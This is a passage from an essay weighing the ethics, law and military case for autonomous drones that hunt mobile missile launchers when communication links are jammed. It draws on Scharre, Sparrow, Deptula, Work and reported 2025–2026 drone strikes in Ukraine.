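The operator may nevertheless have information that the drone lacks. A satellite may have detected a launcher leaving a tunnel four miles away, refugees may have entered the valley, or the governments may have agreed a ceasefire ten minutes ago. An operator who approves the attack based on the text and this other information is making a real decision about whether to attack here and now, even though only the software has recognised the vehicle. That approval would probably make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition,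 because an operator selected the individual target.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), whose members oppose these weapons, would want much more. Its minimum standard, which Scharre quotes in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, requires a person to have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to stop the attack quickly. Scharre objects that a strict reading would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. An operator given only a line of text certainly fails the standard, but so does a gunner firing at a map reference.

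Sparrow doubts that a drone keeps the advantages of autonomy if it has to contact a human operator, since it loses speed and the ability to work without communications. Sparrow also points out that a machine that cannot make ethical judgments reliably cannot be trusted to detect when it needs help with one. This is a good objection to a drone that refers only hard cases to an operator, but an army can avoid it by having the drone refer every launcher whenever it has a link.

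The third premise is therefore true less often than the phrase "jammed link" suggests, because it holds only when no relay, burst transmission or low-bandwidth signal gets through before the launcher fires or hides. For those cases, orders have to specify whether the drone may attack without hearing from an operator. If it needs approval, the enemy can protect its launchers by jamming, but if it may attack unless told not to, jamming removes the last human check.

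### Identification and risk

The plausibility of the fourth premise depends on where and when the drone searches, because recognition software does much worse in unfamiliar places and lorries far outnumber launchers. The premise is most plausible at a tunnel under surveillance or moments after a launch.

Advocates reply that people make these mistakes too. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, cites an analysis that attributed about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification of targets, mostly by human operators. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, overloaded by several apparent threats at once, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Work thinks better software for combining the data might have prevented this. In both examples, software could help while a person still makes the decision, so they are better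 evidence for decision aids than for removing the person.

Sparrow rejects average human performance as the standard. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot defend itself by saying that other armies kill three. Soldiers can obey the rules fully, so we may demand that they do. But even careful people make honest mistakes, which are different from negligence. If a commander has only two ways to stop a missile, it is hard to see why the one that endangers fewer civilians should be forbidden because it is automated.

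An average error rate also does not reflect the danger that identical drones will all make the same mistake. Scharre calls a person who authorises each attack a firebreak, because after the first bad strike others can hear of it and change their procedures. Drones without a communications link cannot receive the warning. If they mistake a new model of timber lorry for a launcher, they will go on doing so until they run out of weapons or time. The loss of communications that seemed to justify autonomy also prevents anyone from correcting the error.

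The fifth premise combines law and policy. A strike on an empty road may pass legal tests that a strike beside a village would fail, but Scharre argues that a weapon could be neither illegal nor unethical and still be "stupid" to use if it started an accidental war. If the launcher carries a nuclear warhead, the first premise is much stronger, because so many people could die, but the fifth is weaker, because destroying the launcher may frighten its owner into firing the others. The two premises are most compatible when the enemy has already begun to fire nuclear missiles.

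Even if all five premises hold in one case, a government has to give permission as a general rule, before it knows the circumstances of future cases. Scharre found that people who doubted that governments would stay within narrow limits tended to favour a ban, since any permission might widen. Others feared that a ban would bind only the states that obey the law. Inspectors could not easily check compliance either, because software determines whether a drone needs human approval before attacking, and the drone looks the same from outside.

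### Why such weapons stayed rare

In 2014, Scharre asked why, if autonomous weapons that search for their own targets are so useful, armies had not bought many of them long ago. The technology behind the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, was decades old, yet Scharre knew of no other weapon in service that loitered over a wide area and attacked the targets it found.

Armies had already accepted some automation in defensive weapons. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that could fire by themselves under human supervision. Those systems guard a known place against missiles that arrive too quickly for people to discuss a response, whereas a weapon hunting mobile launchers has to search a large area for a target that may not be there.

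According to naval officers whom Scharre cites, the US Navy retired the anti-ship Tomahawk because nobody really understood how to use it. Ships had no good way of telling where the Soviet vessels were, so their officers did not know where to fire. If they had known, an ordinary homing missile would have been enough. An autonomous weapon that searches for its own target is therefore most useful when its owner knows the target's general area but not its exact location.

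Launchers often fall in between, but LOCAAS did not enter service. It could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles. Work says that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. The size of the search area also limited its use. A circle of 62 square miles has a radius of about 4.4 miles, which a launcher moving at 30 miles an hour covers in nine minutes. Unless the munition was already close when the launcher fired, the launcher could leave the search area before the munition arrived.

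Later designs moved back towards human control. Scharre noted that a person chose the target for the Harop, the newest version of the Harpy, and that engineers were adding a human role to a new version of LOCAAS. Commanders generally want a communications link to the weapon to avoid killing their own troops or civilians and wasting expensive munitions. Scharre thought governments would inevitably face a difficult choice about whether unmanned vehicles could attack targets of opportunity when jamming broke that link.

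#### What has changed since 2014

The war in Ukraine has brought that choice much closer. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine have been increasing their work on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that a Shahed attack drone with a camera, an AI module and a radio link first appeared in combat in June 2025. That October, near Pokrovsk, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that reportedly picks its own targets. In 2026 Russia unveiled the Geran-4, another drone said to find and strike targets by itself.

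Ukraine has moved in the same direction. Trench Art described autonomous attack drones hitting Russian supply lines in July 2026 and included a picture of one about to strike a van. But CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and found that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. Many drones described as autonomous may be steering themselves to a target an operator has picked.

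The best-documented Russian case so far is a strike on 6 July 2026, in which a small winged drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. The investigators believe they can prove that Russia let AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), a campaign newsletter, adds that they found no antenna. Operators had sent the drone towards the station, where its software reportedly picked out propane tanks, but the drone missed them and hit a wall.

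The evidence comes from only one side of the war, although wreckage without an antenna is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's brochure. If the account is right, nobody could have recalled the drone, and the three people died because it flew badly, even though it may have recognised the tanks correctly. An autonomous weapon hunting missile launchers could fail in the same way near a village.

Such weapons are appearing now partly because the hardware is cheap and jamming gives armies a reason to use them. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone carried a small Nvidia computer, which the company does not sell in Russia but buyers can find through resellers. These weapons avoid the problem that defeated the anti-ship Tomahawk because people send them to places where targets are common or fixed. The operators in Zaporizhzhia knew where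 the petrol station was, and a supply road has vehicles on it every day. A drone looking for one of a few hundred launchers in North Korea would still face the Tomahawk's problem.

### Who answers for a mistake

Some objections would remain even if the software never confused a lorry with a launcher. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. Sparrow then imagines an intelligent machine that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and asks whom a court should punish.

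Sparrow argues that sending an autonomous weapon to war is wrong because nobody can fairly take the blame for what it does. It would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong target, or if the machine learned to do things they could not predict. The commander did not control the machine's choice, so punishing the commander would also be unfair. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to control but cannot bear full moral responsibility.

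Philosophers have disputed several steps in the argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Simpson and Müller argue that people can assign responsibility for robots, and that some lethal malfunctions may be permissible because it can be acceptable to impose certain risks on others. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that it is incoherent to suppose a machine makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.

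Under the last proposal, a named general would sign for every strike by a launcher hunter in the valley between five and seven in the morning. If a strike killed a lorry driver, the driver's relatives would at least have somebody to hold to account. This would be fair only if the general knew the drone's error rates and the traffic and could refuse to sign, because an officer ordered to sign without access to the test results would be a scapegoat.

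Sparrow's argument also applies less to this drone than its title suggests. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble artillery and other long-range weapons that may go astray. In the later article, Sparrow says the responsibility argument probably needs a richer kind of autonomy. A drone that compares vehicles with a fixed profile has no motives. Its commander can know in advance that it will attack whatever matches, even if nobody can say exactly which lorries will match. The responsibility gap would grow if the drone learned during the war and changed what it classified as a launcher.

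### Dignity and machines that target machines

The dignity objection concerns the people the weapon kills lawfully. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and be able to justify to them what we do. Sparrow suggests that when a machine selects the target, there may be no one who decides that this particular person should die.

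Sparrow then raises a strong objection to this argument. The officer who launches an autonomous weapon intends to kill whoever it finds, without knowing who that will be, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know who is there either. If the officer who fires the missile can respect the enemy, so can the one who launches the autonomous weapon. Sparrow therefore relies instead on social convention. Mutilating a corpse is wrong because it expresses contempt, even though it causes no suffering, and public revulsion suggests that people see killing by robot in a similar way. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* likewise treats "almost universal repugnance" as something campaigners could use to establish a new principle of human control.

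Public revulsion at autonomous weapons is weaker evidence against using them on missile launchers than against using them to hunt people. Someone who tells a pollster that robots should not be allowed to kill may be picturing a machine chasing a soldier. It is also hard to see how an operator who looks at the roof of a launcher for seven seconds and presses a button shows its crew more respect than a machine would. A human decision would have a more practical benefit for the crew if the operator noticed that they were surrendering.

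In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, Canning, an engineer at a US Navy research centre, tries to avoid the objection by proposing to "let the machines target other machines" and leave human targets to human operators. An autonomous weapon would attack an enemy's weapon or the projectile it fires, but not the person using it. It might first warn the enemy to abandon the weapon, or use a non-lethal device to drive them away from it. An operator could switch the same machine between autonomous attacks on weapons and human-controlled attacks on people. Canning's motive was partly economic, since assigning an operator to every armed machine would make large fleets slow and expensive.

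A mobile launcher is a machine with a crew. Canning admits that people may die, but calls this a "secondary consequence" of attacking the weapon. This proposal has the same difficulty as the Red Cross proposal, because the crew would still die without a human decision. A warning would make it more convincing, but a crew who hear one may fire at once or drive into a tunnel. The warning is safest when the launcher is stuck, and in that case there is also time to ask a human.

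A smaller weapon might be a better way to follow Canning's idea. Scharre gives as one example of a lawful use a small robot that attaches itself to a vehicle and disables it with a small shaped charge. If the charge wrecked the arm that raises the missile, the crew might survive, and a mistaken attack on a lorry would damage the lorry without killing its driver. The robot would have to be very precise, because the missile beside it is full of propellant, and the enemy might soon repair the arm. But a weaker weapon would protect people in the wrong vehicle as much as a large improvement in the software would.

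### The military case

Deptula (2024), a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons could apply force more ethically than any other means. He gives three main reasons: greater accuracy, fewer misidentified targets and stronger deterrence.

Deptula's argument about accuracy draws on experience commanding the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998–99. Iraqi troops there had put air-defence weapons near sites that the law of war protects, and Deptula had aircraft attack the weapons with inert bombs, which contain no explosive and destroy by impact. Better guidance would make such attacks possible more often. A precise hit on a launcher's cab or lifting arm could spare the houses nearby, but precision does not help if the vehicle is actually a lorry.

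On identification, Deptula points out that software does not get tired, hungry or frightened, and that an unmanned aircraft can stay for hours and take "all the time necessary" before it attacks. This is an advantage over the F-15E crews of 1991. However, a remotely piloted drone can wait just as long while its link holds, and waiting helps least when the missile is already upright. Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate, because by definition they can select targets. But a weapon can meet that definition and still reliably select the wrong things, such as cranes instead of launchers.

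On deterrence, Deptula says that cheap autonomous aircraft could make up for the decline in the number of American combat aircraft and keep people out of the enemy's reach. A force that completes the kill chain faster could end a war sooner, with fewer dead on both sides. Deptula thinks that opting out is unrealistic while China and Russia develop the technology, and that treaties will not restrain countries that already break them. This reasoning is less reassuring in the case of North Korea, which has more reason to fire early if an enemy can destroy its launchers quickly.

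Work makes a narrower argument that is harder to answer. He says that requiring a human to supervise every weapon in real time could lead commanders to use cruder ones. He gives the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions, which choose which vehicles to hit within seconds, so controlling them live would take 40 operators. If the rule excluded this bomb, a commander might use unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

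The same could happen with launchers. Someone who isn't allowed to send a drone into the valley might scatter mines on its roads, as someone apparently did in Iran, or shell every clearing where a launcher might park. A drone with a good profile would be more selective than either. But Work's argument supports using the drone only when the alternative is a crude weapon. If a relay aircraft would restore the link for another half hour, the drone should be compared with one whose operator can see the target.

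### Five rules for a drone without a link

An army has to turn these arguments into orders. A drone has lost contact with its operators and sees a vehicle that its software classifies as a probable launcher. It might be under any of five rules:

- Never strike. The drone only watches, and reports when it can.
- Strike only with approval. An operator has to say yes to each target.
- Strike unless vetoed. The drone announces the target, waits for a minute, and attacks if nobody objects.
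- Strike only inside an area and period that a commander has opened.
- Strike wherever found.

| Rule | If the vehicle is a launcher | If it is a decoy | If it is a civilian lorry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never strike | It may fire or hide, and only another weapon can stop it | The army loses some time watching it | The army loses some time watching it |
| Only with approval | It may fire or hide before the link returns | The drone waits, perhaps missing a real launcher elsewhere | The driver is safe unless the link returns and the operator makes a mistake |
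| Unless vetoed | It has an extra minute to fire or hide | The drone wastes a weapon and reveals itself | The people in it probably die, because no veto can arrive |
| Inside an opened area and period | It escapes if it is outside the area or arrives late | The drone wastes a weapon if the enemy guessed the area | The people in it probably die if they entered the area in that period |
| Wherever found | The army loses no time, but nobody has checked that the strike still makes sense | The drone wastes a weapon anywhere | The people in it probably die, wherever they are |

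Without a link, the approval rule has the same immediate effect as a ban on striking, and the veto rule differs from unlimited permission only by a one-minute delay. A government that calls its drones supervised because operators can veto their attacks is therefore not promising any supervision when jamming works. It could fix the rule by requiring the drone to hold fire unless it has confirmed the link is open, but then jamming would protect the launchers again.

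The rules differ again when the link can carry only a little data. If 200 bits can get through, an operator can approve or veto a strike based on a text message and whatever else the staff know. The approval rule is then usable in much heavier jamming than one might expect. It also fails more safely than the veto rule, because the weapon does not strike if a message is lost, so the driver of a lorry mistaken for a launcher is not killed.

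An invented example shows how limiting where drones may strike can change what they destroy. Over several weeks, drones without communication links detect 100 probable launchers. Forty are near known tunnels or fresh firing points, in areas that commanders have opened to strikes. These are 30 launchers, eight decoys and two lorries. The other 60, spread around the country, are 15 launchers, 15 decoys and 30 lorries. Drones allowed to strike wherever they find a match destroy 45 launchers and 32 lorries, while drones limited to the opened areas destroy 30 launchers and two lorries.

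That result depends on commanders opening areas where launchers are common and lorries are rare. If they open half the country to be safe, the area rule becomes hard to distinguish from allowing strikes on launchers wherever they are found. The enemy can also adapt by putting decoys outside the tunnels it expects the attacker to watch.

An army could combine two of the rules, so that a drone needs approval while it has a link and may strike without one only inside an area that a commander has opened for a set period. Jamming would then no longer protect a launcher at a watched tunnel, and on a public road the drone would hold its fire. The length of the period matters a lot because the commander cannot close the area once the link is lost, even if refugees have arrived or the war has ended. The permission therefore has to expire by a clock on the drone. A period of twenty minutes limits how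 long the drone could kill someone on outdated orders, but it may also end just before the launcher comes out.
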